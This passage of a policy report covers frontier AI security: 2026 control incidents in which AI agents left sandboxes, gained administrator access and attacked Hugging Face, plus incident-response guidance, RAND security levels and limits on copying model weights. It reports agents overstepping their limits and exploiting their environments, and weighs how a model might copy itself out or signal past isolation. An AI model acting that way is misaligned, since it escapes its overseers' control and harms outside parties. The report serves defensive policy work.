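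Practices 6 and 7, neither of which requires new technology, would probably have made the most difference at OpenAI. A firm rule on shutting down undesired activity might have ended the test on 27 June, and a proper check of containment might have delayed the restart on 7 July.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or preserve human oversight. Those limits can be "explicit or implicit", which matters in the British case because AISI had never told its agents to leave strangers alone. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The failed attempt to get online on 8 May fits this description, and a company that recorded near-misses would have had two months' warning.

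"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to act. If an outsider hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the harm, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. An event can be both, as the Hugging Face attack was. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission may cause a control incident without any hacking.

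*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it does not quantify "highly capable". It says the practices apply especially to models before release and to models with reduced safeguards, and may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. A few days later, an NSA press release (2026) made the intended audience less clear by strongly encouraging every organisation using SI to adopt the practices. The release also describes control incidents as having real-world impacts, whereas the document's definition includes incidents that affect no outsider. The document's narrower audience and broader definition make more sense together, because organisations running the riskiest tests should count failures even when no outsider is affected, and a shop with a customer-service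 agent has little use for most of the ten practices.

### British and Australian guidance

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, with help from the NCSC. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has made the three changes it promised in August. Staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default. Monitors watch each test as it runs and can flag or block actions that go beyond the task. Test designers assume that a capable model may do more than it was asked to, limit in advance how far it could go, and check that the intended route to a solution works.

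This last check deals with a cause that the American technical controls do not directly address. Impossible or apparently impossible tasks contributed to both July incidents, and removing the ones that are broken by mistake takes little effort. But tests must still include some hard tasks that no model has yet solved, in order to measure progress. OpenAI's answer is to train its models to report a broken task or stop safely when they can't finish one. Removing broken tasks and training models this way are both sensible, but neither is a reason to relax the barriers.

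On 12 October AISI set out a wider programme in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The Prime Minister had promised in September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. AISI says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing them. It wants to work out better practices with developers, and these could later inform formal technical standards, but it says it is not seeking to impose requirements on frontier developers. Britain and the United States therefore both began with voluntary measures, although AISI's statement goes further by raising the possibility of formal standards.

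The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (12 November 2026) is narrower in that it covers tests of hacking ability and tests of AI for use in cyber defence, but not agents in everyday use. It concentrates on the riskier tests, in which agents can run code, use credentials or reach networks, or in which the tester has turned safeguards down. It is wider in another way, because it is meant for any organisation that runs such tests, including small and medium businesses, and isn't limited to frontier models.

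Under the Australian advice, organisations should work out beforehand how an agent might misuse its tools, issue credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. They should not rely solely on written instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. After its agents misbehaved, AISI also concluded that containment should not depend on a model keeping to its limits. The American practices call for clear instructions, but as one control among many.

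A standard limited to hacking tests would have come too late for OpenAI. The company's first warnings came during training rather than evaluation, from agents working on a spreadsheet and looking for a file about proteins. The American practices cover both training and evaluation, which on this evidence is the better choice.

### Does this belong in a security standard?

The best reason for the protocols to cover AI systems that break the rules is that the defences against them overlap so much with the defences against human intruders. OpenAI's technical report concludes that least privilege, separated networks and strong authentication are as important as ever, and that every security aim needs several independent controls because any one may fail. The American practices refer throughout to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. A company that discovers an intruder with administrator access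 to a research cluster has to respond in much the same way whether the intruder is a spy, a hijacked AI agent or an AI agent acting without instructions, and in the first hours it may not know which it faces.

NIST has begun to treat these cases together. In November it published findings from a workshop with more than 400 participants, which covered attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. As part of the follow-up, it plans to update its general incident response guidelines, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

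The main objection is that security measures do not change what a model is inclined to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and later understood that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded the models for exploiting their surroundings. An auditor can check whether a sandbox is sealed, but checking whether a model will try to leave it is much harder, and a standard that required proof that a model is aligned could not be enforced at present.

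Protecting weights and restraining agents can also require different measures. Limits on large data transfers, for example, would not have stopped the agent in AISI's test from writing to a stranger. None of the 19 actions AISI reported was a theft of weights. A developer could meet a demanding standard against theft and still release an inadequately restrained agent to the public.

A frontier security standard that covered every control incident would reach a large part of the economy, because unauthorised payments and misdirected machinery can happen wherever a business uses agents. The standard would then lose the main advantage of being narrow. It makes more sense to include the measures that keep agents within bounds during training and testing: isolation, live monitoring, the power to stop a run and a duty to report. Separate rules should cover how developers train models to behave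 well and how other businesses use agents day to day.

Even that limited set of duties would bind different organisations from a rule against theft, because an outside tester can cause a control incident without ever having a copy of the weights. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. A duty limited to the few most advanced models would then miss equally dangerous tests of other models. It would be better for this part of the standard to cover anyone who runs highly capable agents with real tools and reduced safeguards. That group is still small and would not include most businesses that use AI.

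The burden on this group is real but probably bearable. With government help, AISI finished the first phase of its changes in about two months. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research, though it was rebuilding systems at a much larger scale and after a serious failure. Tight restrictions can also make a test less informative, because a model without internet access may look less dangerous than it would be if a human attacker used it. AISI is trying to keep its tests realistic by controlling internet access more finely instead of removing it.

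Such a standard should apply before a model's release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never for sale, so European reporting rules may not cover it. A rule that took effect only when a company offered a model to customers would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the prototype, which did more of the damage.

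## How strong should protection be, and when should it rise?

The common scale for how strongly a model is protected is the five security levels in the RAND study. AI companies have published policies that tie increases in security to what a model can do in tests, but the policies differ a good deal and the companies can rewrite them.

### The five security levels

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attacks it would probably stop. The levels match its five grades of attacker, OC1 to OC5.

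| Level | Attacks it should stop | How confident the definition is | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Likely stops them | None specified |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | Likely stops most | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Likely stops them | 2 |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states (OC4) | Likely stops most | 4 |
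| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most | 8 |

These definitions contain no percentages, and "most" is weaker than it may sound. A system that stopped nine in ten ordinary state operations would qualify as SL4, but a state that made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The SL5 wording is weaker still, since it requires only a plausible claim. Hardly anyone outside an intelligence service could test that claim, which is why Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command to attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises.

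Each level adds measures to those of the levels below it. At SL1, a company gets much of its protection by using modern devices and cloud services. SL2 means doing the fundamentals thoroughly everywhere, but it doesn't cover the threat from insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, defenders have to assume that the attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. At SL4, they stop trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. At SL5, they keep all weights that aren't used to serve customers on a network with no outside connection.

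Security levels such as SL3 describe systems, though people often apply them to whole companies. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, service to customers, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. A developer may guard its training cluster well but its research machines badly. Extra effort in one place doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one poorly protected copy.

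The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about details at SL3 and about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The lists of measures are therefore much more reliable for the lower levels than for the higher ones. RAND also warns that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

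In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible, that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies, and that some of the work could take years. It generally advises organisations to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, but says those that must climb several levels within a few years should start the slow work early. Later figures are targets rather than forecasts, and come from people who want SL5 built. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, gave the goal of enabling US developers to deploy SL5 within three years, or by about May 2028. Nevo proposes a government programme lasting two to three years.

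### Which capabilities call for more security?

RAND deliberately does not specify which models need which security level. Companies use capability triggers to make that choice. A developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests its models for them, and strengthens security when a model reaches a threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links most clearly to RAND's scale, recommending a security level for each of five "critical capability levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capability areas, with thresholds called High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, a High result triggers security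 controls in all three areas, but OpenAI had not yet specified what a Critical result would trigger.

| Measured ability | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, for the whole industry | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people make chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft; about SL4 if the model can replace scarce experts in creating new weapons | Security controls at High |
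| Hacking | SL2+ | No separate threshold | Security controls at High |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | SL2+ | No separate threshold | Not tracked |
| Greatly speeding up AI research | SL3 | About SL4 if the rate of progress doubles | Security controls at High |
| Fully automating AI research | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | About SL4 | Critical response unspecified |

Google added SL2+ to the scale. It means SL2 with extra measures, such as background checks and round-the-clock intrusion response, against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google has adopted RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's lists of measures, so two developers could honestly claim the same level with different defences.

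Google DeepMind bases its choice for weapons on the view that the people who would gain most from a model's help are not very capable thieves. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that a more capable thief would sell or publish the weights, although the company acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging. For hacking, it concedes that states might want such a model but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the harm, so that stronger security would not be worth the loss of innovation. This assumes that defenders will adapt quickly, and Nevo expects the opposite.

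Models that can do AI research get more protection because a thief could use them to build better models. Google recommends only SL3 for a model that has greatly sped up AI research, because it thinks the gains would come from whole systems of models and tools, not from the weights alone. Once a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost, the company considers SL4 justified even if it substantially reduces innovation.

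Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define and revised it again in July 2026. The company would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It would also count a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation were a plausible cause and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. For example, if more chips and better methods normally multiply the effective computing power behind AI by nine each year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81, which is two years of progress in one.

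Neither company explicitly calls for SL5, even for a model that could automate its own improvement. Anthropic's requirements could reach that level, because they would depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. But SL4 is meant to protect against states' ordinary operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation.

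### What has changed since 2025?

Google DeepMind (2025) first attached recommended security levels to its capability thresholds in February 2025, with SL2 for misuse. The April 2026 version of its framework raised that level to SL2+. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, welcomes the change but objects that the framework does not specify who could block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

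The framework also lets Google DeepMind accept a lower level of security if it matches what other developers give to similar models, or if the company thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The first exception makes sense when anyone can already download an equally capable model. It is much harder to defend when both models are closed, because each company could justify weak security by pointing to the other.

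Anthropic calls its current set of safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). On 14 May 2025 it loosened its policy by excluding sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state has compromised, from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". ASL-3 therefore requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

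Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that these people were more likely to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards than to steal it. It added that few employees would be capable of the theft. But one employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model permanently, whereas a developer can block a trick after discovering it.

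The larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. The new version no longer promises this regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For automated research, it plans ambitious security research and detailed logs of all critical AI development, but it does not promise SL4.

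Some firm commitments remain, though they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. These conditions will rarely hold, because foreign developers are reportedly only four to six months behind and a company seldom has strong evidence about a rival's security.

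Anthropic did add some outside scrutiny. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information a safety researcher would need, the company must get an outside review. Its recommendations for the industry are also stricter about insiders than its own ASL-3 standard. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic wants developers to restrict even malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive.

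OpenAI has changed its published framework least. In May 2026 it said its 2025 framework was still the foundation of its approach, and added a separate document to show how it complies with new laws (OpenAI, 2026). By August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it was preparing to replace the framework.

### From a test result to a required level

Astra prompted much of this rewriting. In early August 2026, internal tests over a few days showed large advances in programming and hacking. OpenAI consulted experts and concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted without proof that Astra had reached the threshold, which is sensible when proof takes weeks and someone might steal the model, or the model might misbehave, before then.

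eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI had already stopped work on Astra when, in mid-August, it described tighter sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. The new monitoring has an overhead of about 20% of computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

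On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws and build working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. It was the first model that OpenAI had placed at Critical, and the company concluded that it needed stronger safeguards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out a general sequence of isolating models during research, testing and closely monitoring them during internal use, and adding protection against misuse when customers get access.

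The trigger worked in that a test result stopped the work and led to stronger controls. But OpenAI had not specified any controls for Critical models in the 2025 framework, so nobody reading it could have predicted which ones Astra would need. The company had to design much of the response after it had found the danger. A developer that reaches a threshold without a prepared response has to stop without knowing what it must do before it can continue.

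Astra might have faced quite different requirements at other companies. Its hacking ability would presumably have reached Google's threshold, for which the company recommends SL2+, a level that isn't designed to stop states. Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking, so its response would have depended on what else Astra could do. A government that wanted a common standard could not simply adopt the companies' existing rules, because they disagree on whether hacking ability alone should raise the level of protection, and by how much.

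Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows the advantage of preparing earlier. The company did not think Claude Sonnet 3.7 needed ASL-3 protections, but began building them because it expected a later model might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the protections were ready when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude more insiders from the threats it covers. Outsiders can't tell whether the company reconsidered the threat or found the original standard too hard to meet in time.

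### Where do the companies stand?

No frontier developer has published its security level in a form that outsiders can check. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was one person's impression from working with the companies, and it is now 18 months old. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so the incident gives little reason to think that SL3 has become routine since Thiergart's estimate.

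Written commitments are easier to examine. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI developers manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

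Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossibly high standards can't fully explain the low scores. In the part of the assessment that includes security against theft, the median was 21%, and matching the best performer on every criterion would again have earned 54%.

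These scores reflect the commitments that Stelling and colleagues found in each company's policy, not how secure the company is. The researchers acknowledge that they did not judge how good the commitments were or whether companies kept them. A company that ignored a detailed policy would therefore score higher than one with excellent security and a vague policy. Scoring also involves judgment. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and Google's move to SL2+.

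In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable test. Most kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development by using phrases like "may consider". Several judged their own risks relative to competitors, which the researchers warn could lower standards across the industry. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. A government could not rely on policies this loose to raise security at the right moment, and the 2026 revisions have only partly fixed this.

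### Should there be a sprint to SL5?

Nevo wants the United States to develop the means to reach SL5 before anyone needs it. The White House would coordinate work on hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as threat intelligence. The government would first study what an SL5 data centre requires, then build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found after training to need extreme protection. Full-scale sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories.

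The proposal would not force any developer to move in. Nevo describes the aim as "optionality", meaning the country could raise its security quickly if a model became important enough. Developing the tools need not slow AI research, and the government could decide later whether to require them, pay companies to use them or keep them for its own systems.

Thiergart sees more urgency and argues that the radical simplification of computer systems that SL5 requires should happen within one to two years. The reason is that AI may come to automate AI research, and progress might then accelerate so quickly that a country could permanently lose its lead after a few weeks of sabotage. This argument holds even if China has caught up and doesn't need to steal American models, because evenly matched rivals would each have strong reasons to disrupt the other. Thiergart also doubts that any security could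 contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, and sees strong containment as a way to gain time.

Sceptics, including some of RAND's experts, doubt that any company can keep out a determined state. Their view can't be tested yet because nobody has built an SL5 system for a frontier model. RAND included only measures that it thought feasible without novel research, which is some reason for optimism. But it also found that companies would need new hardware to serve customers from an SL5 system, and Thiergart lists as an open question whether they could serve customers at all.

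This is a good argument against trusting an SL5 label, but it doesn't show that the effort would be wasted. A defence that fails against the most determined attack can still stop many others. It can also force a state to spend more, take longer and risk discovery. States can mount only a few top-priority operations at a time.

Others object that the delay would do more harm than theft. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Thiergart, who supports SL5, thinks the strict compartments of secret government programmes would be too expensive for AI developers and that government security clearances take too long. Much of the industry's technical staff is not American, and few of its engineers want to move to a remote desert site.

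How much delay a developer should accept for better security depends heavily on how likely theft is. Suppose a developer is five months ahead of a foreign rival, theft would wipe out the whole lead, and better security would eliminate the risk. If the chance of theft is 50%, the developer should accept a delay of up to two and a half months. If the chance is 10%, it should accept only about two weeks. These figures are illustrative, and they leave out sabotage and the harm a stolen model could do to the public, both of which would justify a longer delay. They also assume that the thief has enough chips to use the model. But they show why someone who considers state theft unlikely can reasonably oppose even a modest slowdown.

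Both Google and Anthropic add that one company's sacrifice achieves little unless the others follow. Google DeepMind considers its recommended levels "of limited social utility" if the rest of the field ignores them. This is true when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief can choose the easiest target. But when one company is clearly ahead, a thief who wants the best model has to steal it from that company, so the argument no longer holds. The leader's security matters most, and a standard could reasonably require more of it than of a company a year behind.

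Requiring SL5 today would make no sense. If RAND's assessment still holds, no developer could comply, and the rule would amount to a ban on frontier models. Nevo's study and pilot sites are much easier to justify. They cost far less than the full programme, and they would replace some of the guesswork about SL5 with evidence by showing whether a model can serve customers under such protection.

They would also deal with a weakness in all three companies' policies, which is that test results come too late to trigger security work that takes a long time. OpenAI could tighten permissions and sandboxes within weeks of its finding about Astra, but nobody can build a shielded data centre or replace a hardware supply chain that quickly. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones, which warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. This probably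 gives months of notice, but SL5 would take years. A developer that waits for a model to automate AI research before it starts on SL4 or SL5 will have to stop work for a long time or carry on without the protection. Governments and companies therefore have to base decisions about buildings and hardware on forecasts of what models will be able to do, and they will sometimes spend the money too early.

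## What would the protocols require around the model weights?

All proposals for protecting weights start by limiting the number of copies and the people and programs that can access them, but they differ in how strict they are. At many technology companies, a researcher with permission can work freely with valuable files on the internal network. By contrast, the strictest published draft would require companies to keep the weights in a shielded building, on machines with no outside connection, where staff could run only code that the company had tested and approved.

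### Ordinary practice

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* describes how the industry body's member companies approach security. Most of these measures are not specific to AI. The Forum recommends giving people and programs only the access they need, and requiring two or more administrators to act together on critical tasks. Under this approach, a company also logs what users do, divides its network into zones, and encrypts weights in storage and in transit. The Forum recommends AES-256, a widely used cipher with a 256-bit key, for storage, and TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, for transfers.

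RAND turns similar principles into specific rules in its first two levels. SL1 requires little more than encryption, a list of who may access the weights and a record of who did. SL2 bans weights from laptops and other local devices. Anyone who interacts with the weights, or with code that can access them, must use a physical security key, either every time or whenever about a minute has passed since the last check. Each interaction goes into a log that nobody can edit.

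These rules work well against stolen passwords and lost laptops, with only some inconvenience to staff, who can't take a model home or share an account. But at SL2 the whole development team can still have access, and a researcher may copy the weights to another internal server as long as the same protections apply there. An employee who decides to steal the model faces few obstacles beyond the risk of being caught.

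### Taking away direct access

SL3 is meant to stop that employee, or an outsider using the employee's account. The main change is that nobody, however senior, can open the weight files directly. Staff have to use an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests several designs for it.

The simplest interface offers a few approved operations, such as sending text to the model and receiving its answer. Safe operations are hard to choose because some that look harmless can expose the weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, a script can call it repeatedly until it has them all. An engineer can also extract the weights by running the model with a specially chosen loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training).

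Another design lets researchers run any code they like but limits how much data can come out. RAND gives the example of a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. It also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, with no more than 50 accounts. Under that quota, a thief with one account would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte, but an intruder who controlled all 50 would need only 20 months. For work that needs complete freedom, RAND proposes a locked room where engineers can do what they want with the weights on a computer that has no network connection, provided that no storage device enters or leaves.

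RAND would limit restricted-output access to 100 people, the locked room to 50, and the power to make copies to 20. Its experts disagreed strongly about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would ease the dispute, because the number of people using the model matters less if none of them can copy it.

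RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, needs full access to the weights. SL3 would therefore make some safety research considerably harder until someone builds tools that comply.

SL4 moves many of these protections from software into hardware, because a state's hackers may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. Physical limits on every network connection would keep the total amount of data leaving each year to a small fraction of the weights' size. Requests would pass through simple, specialised chips that cannot run new programs. Staff could not bring phones or laptops near the machines, and neither one person nor two together could reach the machines without further approval.

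Changes to the interface's code would have to wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues could object. The delay would stop an intruder who takes over several employees' computers at night and uses one account to approve changes made from another. RAND also wants developers to plant a program inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet. If it succeeded, developers would know that the isolation had failed. Such a test might have exposed the gaps in OpenAI's sandboxes in May 2026.

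RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet SL4. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it relies on so much other code. A developer would have to put great effort into securing that software or write its own.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, is trying to write a specification for SL5 that a builder could follow, which RAND did not do. In *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) date the project to March 2025 and describe a technical group of about 100 people, including government specialists, staff from data centre companies and the developers' engineers.

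The SL5 Task Force wants frontier developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers should be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. This is possible only if the buildings and chips already exist, so the first version of the requirements, 0.1, covers only those that take years to prepare. It adds AI-specific instructions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. A full version would build on the US rules for cloud services that hold secret government data.

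The draft has no legal force. It is useful mainly because, unlike most company policies, it is specific enough for engineers to estimate its cost and criticise it.

### A closed network with enclaves inside it

Under the draft, a developer would build, train and run its covered models on a network with no outside connections. Inside this network it would set up weight enclaves, small isolated sections for the machines that need direct access to the weights. Most researchers would work outside the enclaves and send requests to them. A remote intruder would have no path to the weights, but staff would lose access to the internet and every online service they normally use when working on machines on the network.

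New data would still have to come in. Under the draft, it would go first to a physically separate staging area, where automated screening looks for poisoned training data and for text that could hijack a model, and people review what is flagged. This is probably the weakest part of the design, because such screening is still unreliable. Spies have also crossed air gaps, the physical separation between a network and the outside world, before. RAND cites an espionage toolkit built for that purpose.

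Inside an enclave, machines would run only code that the company has tested and signed. A digital signature proves mathematically who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. This rule would stop an intruder or a dishonest employee from running a program that copies the weights. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so researchers could not try out quick changes there.

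The rules are looser on the wider network, where code that has not passed full human review can run on confined machines with few privileges. The task force particularly has in mind automated AI research, in which a covered model writes experiments and runs them outside the enclave. OpenAI's agents escaped from broadly similar confinement in 2026. Under the draft, an escaped agent would still be on a closed network and outside the enclave, so it could not easily take the weights, but it could interfere with other people's experiments.

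### Shielded buildings

All of this would sit in what the draft calls Red Zones, built to the standard for rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier with sound insulation and usually no windows. Metal shielding and filtered power would make it much harder for a nearby spy to read the faint signals the equipment gives off.

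Racks that process covered models would need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. The task force's reason is that an advanced model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send a message. There is no known published case of a model doing this, but it is physically possible. RAND cites experiments in which researchers made isolated computers transmit data through their speakers and memory chips.

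People could enter only through a pair of interlocking doors, and two authorised staff would have to be present at all times. The draft also has detailed rules for vetting these staff. It would forbid phones, wireless equipment and video calls. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away. These measures would address burglary, hidden microphones and planted devices, and would make it difficult for one employee to do anything unobserved. They would also make the site an unpleasant place to do research that depends on quick conversations with colleagues elsewhere.

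Enclave traffic that leaves the building would have to run through hardened, alarmed conduits even when the developer has encrypted it. US rules for intelligence facilities normally require this only for unencrypted traffic.

### What the chips would have to do

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing closes part of this gap by making the weights readable only inside an isolated part of the chip, which even the machine's administrator can't inspect. This protects against a hacker who has taken over the computer and against a dishonest employee of the cloud company that owns it. But it also means administrators can't look into the chip's memory when something goes wrong.

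RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that developers should adopt confidential computing, and RAND requires it from SL4 once it is available. The encryption key must originate in the chip's isolated area and never leave it. Only approved code may run there, and only the model's answer may come out. The chip must also resist physical attack.

The SL5 draft extends this to accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation in AI. An accelerator would control its own memory, so the computer hosting it could not read the weights. It would accept only software with a valid signature and prove its identity and settings to another accelerator before exchanging data with it. The chips would encrypt everything they send to one another. They would also detect tampering and might respond by erasing their contents.

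In 2024 RAND found that confidential computing on AI chips was not ready for routine use and did not protect against physical attack. It also called network cards and graphics chips a particularly large gap in hardware auditing. Nvidia has since released newer chips with confidential computing, but in March 2026 the task force still listed as an open question whether accelerators that meet all its requirements would arrive in time.

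One missing feature that is especially difficult to build is a chip's ability to check whole sequences of work. The chip would need it because a compromised host computer might run individually harmless operations in an order that reveals the weights. The task force is unsure whether such checks are feasible for normal training and research. Chip makers have to add security features before a design goes to the factory, so developers need to ask for them well in advance.

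For models that serve customers, RAND prefers a larger version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without ever releasing it. The AI version would hold all the weights and allow only limited use and fine-tuning. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, so the respondents still regard both as unfinished.

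### How slowly must data leave?

The SL5 draft uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave an enclave, which makes the weights slow to steal because they are so large. The limit works even if an attacker has defeated every other defence undetected, and it works equally well against a human thief and an AI model trying to copy itself.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second could move it in about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 93 days.

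However, a thief may not need all of it. RAND notes that a model often still performs well when each weight has only four bits, which would halve the size. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a fraction of these might be dangerous on their own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. The table applies these reductions to the one-terabyte example.

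| Outbound limit | Full copy | Four-bit copy | One-tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, SL5) | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

On the least favourable assumption, a limit of one megabit per second gives the developer only nine days to notice a theft. RAND's SL4 limit is about 80 times stricter, at roughly 13 kilobits per second.

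The SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month looks oddly generous by comparison. RAND expects an SL5 system to meet the SL4 rules as well, and the 50 gigabytes include discs and paper documents, which several people must review before removal. Still, a fixed monthly allowance makes little sense when models differ so much in size. For a one-terabyte model, it amounts to 60% of the weights a year. A limit set as a percentage of model size would be safer, provided the developer calculates it from the smallest copy worth stealing.

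RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. How useful or disruptive the limits are depends largely on what the model is for.

Suppose each active user receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, or 1,600 bits per second. One megabit per second would then support about 625 simultaneous users, and the SL4 limit would support eight. A company with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to transfer the whole model in 83 minutes. A cautious thief who used only 1% of that capacity would finish in about six days. Compressing the text would reduce the bandwidth needed, but images and video would need far more.

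A bandwidth limit can therefore protect a model that a few hundred employees use for research, but it does little to protect a popular commercial product. The SL5 draft instead bans all outside connections, so a developer following it could not sell online access to a covered model. Companies that want SL5 security and also want to serve customers will need hardware that prevents the weights from being released at any speed.

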